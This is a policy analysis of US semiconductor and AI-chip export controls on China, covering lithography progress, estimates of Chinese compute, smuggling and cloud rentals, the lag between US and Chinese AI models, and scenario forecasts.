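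The machines are also outdated. A rival Chinese model from Yuliangsheng, a company in Huawei's network, is comparable to one that ASML designed in 2008, according to Tom's Hardware. Analysts at UBS think China could produce immersion DUV machines in large numbers within two to five years (TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years*, 2026). The AI Futures Project expects Chinese machines good enough for commercial 7 nm production only in the mid-2030s. Both forecasts could be right, because a machine that works well at 28 nm may still print too inaccurately for the repeated patterning that 7 nm requires.

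### The EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that scientists in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The machine, which fills nearly a whole factory floor, could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. TrendForce reported no change by September 2026.

Former ASML engineers working under false names built an EUV machine in China with parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). People in the project said it would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. The controls kept every EUV machine out of China, but people who knew how to build one still went there. The Bucy task force had worried most about this kind of transfer in 1976.

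The government wants the prototype EUV machine to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. The main difficulty is the optics, which the German company Carl Zeiss makes for ASML. The light source also needs work. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed one that it says is 90 percent Chinese. Its output was 15 watts, while ASML's production machines use hundreds. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production.

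Even after China's prototype EUV machine produced a working chip, commercial production would still be a long way off. ASML shipped its first demonstration EUV machines between 2006 and 2008, and TSMC did not use EUV for commercial 5 nm chips until 2020. The AI Futures Project applies the same 12 to 14 year gap to China's 2025 prototype, which would put commercial production between 2037 and 2039. UBS also thinks China is unlikely to have EUV tools within a decade.

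A forecast based only on ASML could easily be wrong. Chinese engineers know which of ASML's experiments failed and don't need to repeat them. For example, ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before settling on droplets of tin. The Chinese state will also pay for years of losses that a private company could not bear. However, ASML could buy from world-leading suppliers, while China has to develop many of its own. Even for DUV, Chinese companies make less than 1 percent of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The late 2030s seem a reasonable guess, but the actual date could be much earlier or later.

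### Would China have done this anyway?

In September 2015, two and a half years before Washington banned sales to ZTE, China published a technical roadmap that set dates for replacing foreign chipmaking equipment. Those who think the controls changed little can cite this roadmap as evidence. CSIS lists its targets, and those for lithography are the easiest to check.

| Target in 2015 | Deadline | Result by late 2026 |
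|---|---|---|
| Chinese makers supply half of 90 nm lithography machines | Before 2020 | The main Chinese model has negligible sales |
| China produces immersion DUV machines | Before 2025 | First five delivered for testing in July 2026 |
| China produces EUV machines | Before 2030 | A prototype that has made no working chips |

The roadmap shows that Beijing had chosen its direction before the controls, but it is weaker evidence of how the controls affected timing. The machines were at least a year and a half late, which might suggest that the controls did not greatly accelerate Chinese lithography, though the roadmap's deadlines were ambitions rather than forecasts. Without the controls, the machines might still have arrived in 2026, or Chinese factories might have kept buying from ASML and left the local machines unused.

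Chinese chipmakers became more willing to use domestic equipment after the controls. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had previously dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its factory, but that one was now testing five. China's share of the market for polishing tools, which flatten wafers between steps, rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, just after the first industry-wide rules.

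YMTC, a flash memory maker, provides the best evidence on timing. In 2019, before any significant controls applied to it, the company was worried by what had happened to ZTE and assigned more than 800 people, including some at its suppliers, to remove American technology. Roughly half the equipment in its factories was still American when the controls arrived in 2022. Since then it has moved towards factories with mostly Chinese tools. Its desire for independence had a limited effect while Applied Materials and Lam Research were still willing to sell to it. However, factories replace equipment slowly, so some of the shift after 2022 may have been coming anyway.

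The size of the effect is the hardest thing to establish. CSIS collected data on research spending by the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers and found that it grew very fast both before and after the controls, though slightly more slowly after 2021. It suggests that the early American measures, from 2018 to 2020, frightened Chinese companies into supporting local suppliers but let those suppliers keep buying American parts and advice. The 2022 and 2023 rules cut off that help when enthusiasm for local tools was already near its peak. Growth may also have slowed because factories had stocked up on imported machines and needed fewer Chinese ones.

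Chinese firms have gained least in lithography, where the controls are strictest, and they came to dominate solar cells with no controls at all. This refutes the simple idea that denial always speeds up replacement. But comparing strictly and loosely controlled tools does not isolate the effect of the controls, because Washington chose to control the tools that are hardest to make.

The controls probably brought forward the switch to Chinese etching, coating and polishing tools, perhaps by several years, because these tools were nearly good enough and mainly lacked buyers. Chinese lithography tools were not good enough, and there is little sign so far that extra demand has helped much.

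### Controlling chips or controlling machines

A ban on chips takes effect sooner than a ban on the machines that make them. Huawei went about three years without an advanced processor of its own after it lost TSMC as a supplier. The Dutch government cancelled a licence to export an EUV machine to SMIC in July 2019, at Washington's request, but SMIC kept improving for years because it had not yet reached the limits of DUV machines. The lack of EUV became a serious problem when SMIC tried to go beyond 7 nm.

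Stockpiled chipmaking machines also stay useful longer than stockpiled chips. Suppose a company stores 100,000 accelerators before a ban, and new chips double in speed every two years. Four years later, its chips are a quarter as fast as the latest ones. If it had instead stored enough machines to make 100,000 chips a year, it would have made 400,000 chips after four years and could still be making more. The machines need spare parts and repairs, so the American push to end foreign servicing could shorten their useful life.

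A ban on chips encourages Chinese self-reliance by sending buyers to Huawei and Cambricon, while a ban on chipmaking machines hinders it by limiting how many chips those companies can get from SMIC. If Washington bans chips but lets SMIC buy any machines it wants, it gives Chinese suppliers a protected market and the equipment to serve it. Something close to this happened to Huawei's phone business between 2020 and 2022.

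Selling chips while withholding chipmaking machines would give Chinese factories fewer customers and less practice, but it would immediately give Chinese developers more computing power. The controls on machines matter more in the long run because they determine how good a substitute for foreign chips China can build. The controls on chips mostly affect how badly China needs that substitute in the meantime.

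### Stockpiles and gaps between allies

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or about 45 a year. Planned domestic output for 2027 is 20 machines, less than half that rate. So for now, China's capacity to make advanced chips depends mainly on imported machines.

China could buy so many chipmaking machines partly because the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had different export rules. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to tighten theirs only in the year after the US controls of October 2022, and did not match them completely. Chinese factories expected the tighter rules and ordered early. In July 2024 the head of ASML said that Chinese customers would have to digest what they had bought, which suggests that many machines had not yet been installed.

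Dutch export rules still allow certain Chinese factories to buy ASML's NXT:1980Di, a machine meant for older chips that can also make 7 nm chips with enough multi-patterning. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, is intended to stop these sales.

American companies also found gaps in the controls. In 2016 the three largest American toolmakers sold about 1.1 times as much equipment in China as the United States exported there. By 2024 the ratio had risen to 3.1, because the companies were shipping more equipment from factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. This shift moved some manufacturing jobs out of the United States and let China keep buying the tools. Industry sources told CSIS that much of it began as a legal way around controls that applied only to exports from American soil.

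Allied governments have commercial reasons to hesitate over the controls. Between 2019 and 2024, China's share of the world market for wafer-coating tools rose by about five percentage points, Japan's fell by about as much, and the American share hardly changed. A Japanese official might conclude that the controls encourage Chinese competitors that take business from Japanese firms first. China accounted for 14 percent of ASML's machine sales in the second quarter of 2026, down from 19 percent in the first.

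Japan could also do more than the United States to slow a Chinese EUV programme, because China would probably have to get the photoresist from Japanese companies. That gives Washington a strong reason to keep Tokyo's cooperation, even if it means accepting a looser rule on some older machine.

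## Computing power and AI models

Chinese AI developers use domestic chips, licensed imports, smuggled chips, and chips rented in foreign data centres. Export controls weaken Chinese AI only if the combined supply falls short of what developers need.

### How much compute China has

Analysts add up different chips by converting them to *H100-equivalents*. They divide each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

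| Channel | Median estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports look small because Nvidia designed most of the imported chips to fit under American export limits. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025. But an H20 has only about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, so together they count as 224,000 H100s. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of China's domestic total.

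The range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends match the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures, so the true total would be near either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a range of about 2.2 to 4 million is more reasonable.

A companion article in ChinaTalk estimated the compute that Chinese developers would need for their models and customers, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Its author admits to a lot of guesswork, so some of this agreement may be luck. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speaker meant 16-bit arithmetic, which is close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China, but only about 800,000 if the speaker meant 8-bit arithmetic.

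A later estimate is much higher. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news report. The two teams used different methods, so the gap between their estimates doesn't measure growth, though fast growth is plausible. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) cites IDC's count of 2.008 million accelerators of all kinds shipped in China in the first half of 2026. If the average chip had 0.3 to 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, those shipments added 0.6 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

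IFP and ChinaTalk both find that China still depends on foreign chip designs. IFP expects American-designed chips to supply about 65 percent of the 2027 total, and in ChinaTalk's figures, everything except domestic chips accounts for 68 percent.

The licensed H200s could have changed the total considerably. IFP calculated that an H200 is almost six times as powerful as an H20. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the new licensing policy cut the performance gap between the best controlled chip and the best exportable one from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. It also found that the speed of Nvidia's best chips in 16-bit arithmetic doubles every 1.43 years. At that pace, the policy reduced the gap from about 6.5 years of progress to about 2.6.

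In practice, few H200s arrived. Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales between July and October 2026. At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that would be roughly 80,000 to 100,000 chips, or about 2 percent of IFP's total.

Estimates of the American advantage also vary. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, at roughly seven to one. IFP gives 16 to one, but for training compute alone. Huawei cannot close a gap of this size soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei's 2026 output would have only about 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, even on very generous assumptions.

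### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China in violation of the controls by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The group thinks this was about a third of all the compute physically in China, or more than half at the top of the range.

The range is so wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The total would be about 350,000 if these cases cover 80 percent of the trade, and about 2.8 million if they cover 10 percent. Both figures assume that every allegation is true and that every chip reached China, which is unlikely. Epoch AI narrowed the range with a separate estimate based on reports about sellers inside China.

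Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree more about the quality of the smuggled chips than about their number. Epoch AI counts 466,000 chips and ChinaTalk 378,000. But Epoch AI thinks far more of the 2025 chips came from Nvidia's newer Blackwell line than ChinaTalk does, and a Blackwell B200 has about as much computing power as two and a half H100s.

Trade statistics suggest that the flow of restricted chips into China continued and perhaps grew. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In *No Red Flags* (December 2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the servers and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. They also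 found at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. They accept that trade records never match perfectly and that some of these servers contain only ordinary processors, but the average price in 2026 was far too high for ordinary servers.

Many finished chips therefore get past the controls, but the controls still put buyers at a disadvantage. In two of the cases that Epoch AI lists, the chips resold for about 30 percent and 100 percent more than the manufacturer's price, and Nvidia will not service them. A 100 percent markup halves the compute a buyer gets for the same money.

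### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent abroad the American chips they could not import. ChinaTalk and IFP both estimate this rented compute at about a million H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates 670,000 to 9 million, with the low end more likely. The high end would require Chinese customers to have rented nearly every American chip on the commercial market.

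BIS's new licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies also covers those that serve companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo, or the foreign subsidiaries of any of these companies. It applies if the supplier of the chips knows that the data centre will provide such customers with "significant" compute. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a data centre can provide these customers with roughly 760 H100s, or about 300 B200s, before the requirement applies. Operators have to add up the compute in data centres that they link to work as one.

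Data centres that already provided more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, the penalty named in the rule is "future export restrictions". BIS is therefore relying for compliance largely on their need to buy the next generation of chips. Morrison Foerster considers it contestable whether some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rental deals are correct, so operators may challenge them.

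The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of buyers in these countries diverting chips elsewhere.

A third part of the rule concerns foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Foundries already had to presume that an advanced chip from a designer without American approval was a restricted data-centre chip. BIS has now given foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome that presumption, which makes it harder for Chinese designers to get restricted chips made abroad.

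If BIS refused every licence and Chinese companies found no replacement, they would lose about 1 million (22 percent) of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents in IFP's estimate. IFP had expected rented compute to reach 2.8 million of China's 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, so the rule could remove nearly a third of the compute China would otherwise have had by then.

Suppliers responded within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. These are strong tactical effects, but a government can loosen a licence requirement as quickly as it tightened it.

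Enforcement has been slow. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List. According to reports summarised by Rhodium Group, the department had earlier paused its investigation of Megaspeed and delayed the listing for months. Epoch AI's tally of alleged cases includes about 50,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to about 111,000 H100s, that Megaspeed imported but that did not appear in its data centres. Nobody has proved that these chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did, but the listing cannot recover any that did.

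### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about 6.5 months, according to IFP's October 2026 study. In November, Wang estimated the gap at six to nine months. Both estimates compare only the most advanced models, so they don't measure how many people each country's developers can serve.

Changes in the lag since 2022 are harder to measure because the tests have changed along with the models, but release dates give a rough idea. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Chinese developers took about a year to produce a comparable model. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched much of its performance with R1 about four months later, in January 2025. The lag seems to have shrunk after the first industry-wide controls and then stopped shrinking or grown a little.

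Chinese developers' progress does not show that the controls failed. Chips take time to affect models because a company has to buy and install them before it can train a model on them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1 is therefore poor evidence about later controls. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have caught up completely.

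The same lag in months also leaves a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. A developer 6.5 months behind has about 69 percent of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only about 32 percent if it doubles every four months.

### Why a large compute gap produces a small lag

It may seem odd that nine times as much compute buys a lead of only half a year. A simple model shows why it could. Suppose the compute that leading developers use for training grows by a factor *g* each year, and better methods reduce the compute needed for any given result by a factor *e* each year. A follower with *k* times less compute than the leader, but the same growth and the same methods, is then behind by

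ln *k* / ln (*g* × *e*) years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months. Doubling every 6 months gives *g* = 4. If *e* is 3, a plausible but uncertain figure, the compute gap produces these lags:

| Leader's compute advantage (*k*) | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 |
| 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 10.6 |
| 16 | 13.4 |

Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. This is much less than the gap between the countries, partly because the United States divides its compute among more companies. With a ratio of 3.5, the model predicts almost exactly the lag that IFP reports. If the ratio is instead 16 to one, IFP's figure for training compute, Chinese developers are doing about twice as well as the model predicts from their chips, and something else must explain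 the difference.

In the model, Chinese developers would fall only about 1.2 months further behind if they lost all their rented compute, which is 22 percent of IFP's total. Losing a third of their compute would add about 2 months, and losing half would add about 3.3. The true effect of the November rule could be larger, because the rented chips are among the newest. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. The delay seems unlikely to matter much, since the chips mostly exchange data with one another during training.

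If the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's stays the same, so does the follower's lag. A control that cuts the follower's compute by a fixed percentage therefore sets its models back once, rather than further each year. The lag keeps growing only if the ratio does.

Differences in spending also explain part of the ratio. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, or about 4.5 times as much per year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. If Chinese companies in general spend 4.5 times less and have 9 times less compute, the controls and the higher prices they cause might explain the remaining factor of about two, or roughly 3 months of lag. This estimate is very crude, because Alibaba might have planned to spend more if it could have bought better chips.

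### Doing more with fewer chips

In November 2024 Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a leading open model trained on H20s. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each word. It also used shorter numbers, which are faster to process, and spread the model across the memory of many chips. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) concluded in *Whack-a-Chip* that better software had eroded the advantage that the controls were supposed to protect.

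Gupta and colleagues are right that a limit on a chip's speed does not limit what a clever developer can do with it. But they compared Hunyuan-Large mainly with other open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and not with the best American models. The H20 was also legal and plentiful at the time, so the case is better evidence against a loose threshold than against hardware controls in general.

A more basic difficulty with the efficiency argument is that American developers can use the same methods. If a new method triples what each chip can do, a developer with 100 chips has the equivalent of 300, but a rival with 900 has the equivalent of 2,700. The follower gains on the leader only if it finds better methods and keeps them to itself for a while, and Chinese developers have published many of theirs.

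Efficiency helps much more when the goal is fixed, such as a chatbot good enough for a bank's customers. The Stanford AI Index, cited by Jin and colleagues, found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A country that wants cheap, useful AI everywhere can eventually reach that goal with the chips it has. As with building a 1960s centrifuge, the required performance does not change over time.

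Jin and colleagues found that after the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers did relatively more work on compute efficiency, such as compressing models and running them on small devices. They also looked at forks, the copies of a software project that programmers make to change it. Around major American policy announcements, forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The difference is modest, about one extra fork per project every eight weeks, and other events at the same time could have contributed to it.

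Chinese companies also release many *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. This helps a developer that is short of chips, because users supply their own hardware and outside programmers improve the model for free. Jin and colleagues found that the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, though the advantage was smaller for large models. The controls are unlikely to be the only reason for this openness. Beijing was promoting open-source software as early as 2015, and giving a model away is an obvious way for a latecomer to win users.

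Chinese developers have described chips as a limit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He had little need to excuse a weak model, since DeepSeek went on to produce R1 with the chips it had. Kyle Chan, a researcher who testified to a House committee in April 2026, listed both capital and compute among the industry's constraints, which fits the spending figures better than Liang's account. A developer can be efficient and still be short of chips, because companies usually work hardest to save whatever they are short of.

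### Distillation

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Learning from an existing solution to a hard problem takes much less compute than working one out. IFP considers distillation a key reason the Chinese lag is so short. Beijing has rejected American accusations that Chinese developers practise it aggressively and maliciously.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. If the relevant compute gap is 16 to one, the simple model leaves about seven months unaccounted for, which would be the combined effect of distillation, efficient methods and all other factors. If the gap between individual companies matters more, the model leaves almost no time unaccounted for.

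Distillation can help a follower catch up but cannot easily put it ahead, because it requires a better model to learn from. It also depends on access to the leader's models, so if American companies kept their best models for their own use, Chinese developers would have less to learn from until those models were released. Parrack is more worried about the theft of models or research secrets, which could erase much of the American lead overnight. Neither distillation nor theft requires the follower to obtain more chips, so export controls on hardware do little to prevent them.

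### Training, serving and experiments

AI developers need compute for three main jobs, and a shortage affects each one differently.

Training a leading model ties up many connected chips for weeks or months, so the size of a country's largest data centre can matter more than its total computing power. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Cottier (2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). But even 5 percent of ChinaTalk's total would be 140,000 H100-equivalents, so a government that badly wanted one very good model could probably find the chips.

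Serving means running a finished model for its users, and it takes more compute as use grows. To produce each word, a chip has to read a large part of the model from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk points out that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for serving, despite its slower arithmetic. China's 1.5 million H20s therefore provide much more serving capacity than the table's figure of 224,000 suggests. When compute for serving runs short, the developer has to raise prices, slow down answers or limit use, but the model's test scores don't fall.

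Researchers decide what to put into the next model by testing many ideas on smaller models, and most of the ideas fail. AI systems now do part of this research, so a company with more compute can also run more of these systems. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. This is close to a square-root rule, under which a company needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast.

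If American developers had been learning 1.9 times as fast for years, and Chinese developers had learned nothing from them, the lag would have grown by almost six months every year, but it has not. Either the advantage in research speed is too recent to have widened the lag, or knowledge has been reaching China through published papers, distillation and people changing jobs about as fast as the Americans have been producing it. Tighter limits on compute would matter more if that knowledge stopped reaching China.

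The lag in months mostly reflects training and experiments. It leaves out running models for users, where the gap is probably widest. Suppose the United States had nine times as much compute as China, and each country spent the equivalent of half of China's compute on research. The United States would then have 17 times as much left for running models. The two countries' models could be equally good, but the United States could run them on a much larger scale.

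### Military use

American officials have most often defended the controls as a way to limit Chinese weapons, but the national totals are discouraging for that purpose. A thousand H100s are less than 0.05% of the compute that ChinaTalk counts. Even the lowest of Epoch AI's estimates for smuggled compute is 290 times that amount.

Public procurement records suggest that the Chinese armed forces have bought few AI chips. For *Silicon Twist* (2022), researchers at CSET examined 24 contracts that military units and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020, and could identify fewer than a hundred AI chips. American companies had designed nearly all of them, and the researchers found no orders for high-end Chinese designs. The contracts show a preference for American chips before the industry-wide controls, but they are weak evidence of total demand, because the military keeps its most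 sensitive purchases secret and can also use the computers of universities and private contractors.

How much compute an army needs depends on what it wants to do. A drone that recognises vehicles runs a small model on a small chip, which is often too weak for the AI controls to cover. A language model for staff officers needs more, but still not much. Suppose 100,000 officers have access to one, a tenth are using it at any moment, and one H100 can serve 50 people at once. Then 200 H100s are enough. If the same army ran 100,000 AI agents around the clock, for instance to look for flaws in an enemy's software, it would need 2,000.

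The armed forces also do not have to train a leading model, since they can adapt a Chinese company's open-weight model. The controls can therefore affect military AI by making that civilian model worse, which leaves Chinese officers with one about half a year behind the American frontier. They can also limit how many copies China can run in a crisis that takes up much of the country's compute. Parrack expects a nine-to-one advantage to let the United States put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. That is a real military benefit, but it requires restricting compute for the whole Chinese economy, a much larger undertaking than the narrow military limits Sullivan promised in 2023.

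It is nearly impossible to keep a few hundred chips from a determined military buyer while hundreds of thousands enter China illegally. The November rule is not designed to prevent this either. A data centre can provide Chinese companies with about 760 H100s before it needs the new licence, nearly four times as many as the staff officers in the example would need. Older American rules still forbid knowingly supplying the Chinese military.

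## Scenario models and the value of a few years

Current figures for chips and models show only what the controls did in their first four years. To estimate the situation in 2030, analysts build a *scenario model*. They pick a policy, make assumptions about the other important factors, such as how many chips Chinese factories will produce, and work out what would follow. They then change one assumption and see how much the result changes.

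For the compute gap between the United States and China, the basic sum is short:

gap = American compute ÷ (Chinese-made + imported + smuggled + rented compute).

Choosing the inputs to a scenario model is harder than doing the arithmetic. Suppose China has the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that IFP estimated in October 2026, and the United States has seven times as many. Companies had asked BIS for permission to send China 3.4 million advanced chips. If each were as powerful as an H100 and they all arrived, the US lead would fall from seven times to about four times. If only 100,000 arrived, which is closer to what happened with the H200, it would fall to about 6.9 times. An analyst who treated the applications as a sales forecast would have greatly overestimated how much the gap would narrow.

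### Rhodium Group's two policies

In December 2026, the commercial research firm Rhodium Group compared two policies that Washington might adopt. Under the first, which it calls transactional, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the largest American cloud companies. Under the second, the administration and Congress strictly enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences for the H200.

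The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms could get from all sources.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 (the peak) | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12, up from 6 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement doubles the gap in 2027. After that, the result depends mainly on Chinese factories. If their production is strong, the gap in 2030 is smaller than the 6 it started from in 2026, but larger than the 3 it would have been under a transactional policy. Comparing only 2030 with 2026 would therefore wrongly suggest that enforcement had failed.

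The ratios are easier to compare when inverted. For every 100 units of compute in the United States in 2030, Chinese firms would have 20 under the transactional policy, or 33 if Chinese production is strong. Under strict enforcement, they would have 6 or 20. Strict enforcement removes about 14 units and strong Chinese production adds about 14, so the two offset each other and the ratio of 5 appears twice in the table.

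Critics of the controls would object that strict enforcement makes strong Chinese production more likely. Even if it raised the chance from 30 to 60 percent, Chinese firms would on average have only about 14 units under strict enforcement, compared with 24 under the transactional policy. The backlash would cancel the whole effect by 2030 only if Chinese production were certain to disappoint under the transactional policy and certain to succeed under strict enforcement. The critics could still be right about 2035, because new factories would keep making chips after the scenarios end.

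A simple model converts these compute ratios into months of lag between AI models. A 12-fold advantage gives a lead of 12 months, and a 7-fold advantage gives about 9. By this rough rule, strict enforcement would add between two and a half and six months to the American lead, depending on the year and on Chinese production. It would also limit how widely Chinese companies could use their models.

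Even the transactional policy requires Washington to close the smuggling routes and end unregulated rentals, which Rhodium considers a condition of any coherent policy. That is a lot to assume when, as Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Other projections of the gap

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites a study estimating that if the United States tightened the restrictions, it would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. This is close to Rhodium's figure of 12, but analysts in this field use many of the same public figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between independent estimates.

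IFP's forecast that American-designed chips will supply about 65 percent of China's compute in 2027 provides another check on Rhodium's gap of 12. Doubling the gap from 6 means halving China's compute, so enforcement would have to remove about three quarters of those chips from the 2027 total. Ending all foreign rentals would achieve about two thirds of that reduction, raising the gap to about 9. The rest would have to come from keeping new chips out of China, because Washington cannot recall those already there. Rhodium's 12 therefore looks more like the most enforcement could achieve than the likely result.

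Anthropic thinks weak Chinese production is much more likely than strong production. It cites a forecast that the total computing power of Huawei's chips will equal 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But that percentage could fall even if Huawei's output grew quickly. If Nvidia's output tripled, Huawei's could rise by half and still drop to 2 percent of Nvidia's.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute told the Senate that American chips could be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's best by 2027. Rhodium's highest estimate for 2030 is also 17 times, but Feith's figure compares single chips. A country can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them.

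Anthropic has a commercial interest in these forecasts, since it competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls. Rhodium's leanings are harder to identify, because it describes both hawks and doves as practising a kind of self-denial and thinks each side ignores the drawbacks of its preferred policy.

### What American chipmakers would lose

Scenario models can also estimate the cost of denial to the country that imposes it. In November 2025 ITIF modelled what American chip companies would lose if they stopped selling to China altogether. China bought $151 billion of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied about half of them, worth $77 billion. Those companies spend 17.7 percent of their revenue on R&D, so the lost sales would cut their R&D spending by about $14 billion. ITIF also projects 80,000 fewer jobs in the industry and almost 500,000 fewer in the rest of the economy.

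| Share of Chinese sales lost | Lost sales in the first year | Fall in R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (full decoupling) | $76.7 billion | 24% |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | 12% |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | 6% |
| 10% (more companies on the Entity List) | $7.7 billion | 2% |

Full decoupling is hypothetical, as ITIF makes clear, and goes far beyond the present controls. ITIF also assumes that American companies could not sell the same chips to anyone else. That is reasonable for a maker of ordinary chips, but not for Nvidia, which has plenty of other customers. ITIF is more cautious about research spending, keeping R&D at the same share of revenue although companies usually cut that share when their revenue falls.

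In the model, Chinese chipmakers pick up only $9 billion of the lost American sales, while South Korean companies gain $21 billion and European ones $15 billion. ITIF divides the sales by each country's current share of the world market, and China's is small. The model therefore leaves out most of the backlash that other critics fear. ITIF also assumes that Washington would not use the foreign direct product rule. If Washington did, South Korean and Taiwanese companies could replace fewer American chips, and China would have fewer chips and a stronger reason to make its own.

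ITIF receives money from technology companies, and several of its main figures come from the American chip industry's trade association. This helps explain why the headline number is for the most extreme case, but it is no reason to reject the calculation, which anyone can check.

The benefits of denial also arrive before its drawbacks. A country that halves its rival's compute benefits within a year or so, but less research today means worse chips several years from now. Whether denial is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how much those first years matter.

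### Could a brief lead be decisive?

A few years could matter enormously if AI soon speeds up its own development. *Recursive self-improvement* means using AI to help build the next generation of AI, which AI companies already do to some extent. In the full version, models would build their successors without human help. Rhodium says this is not yet possible but may be near.

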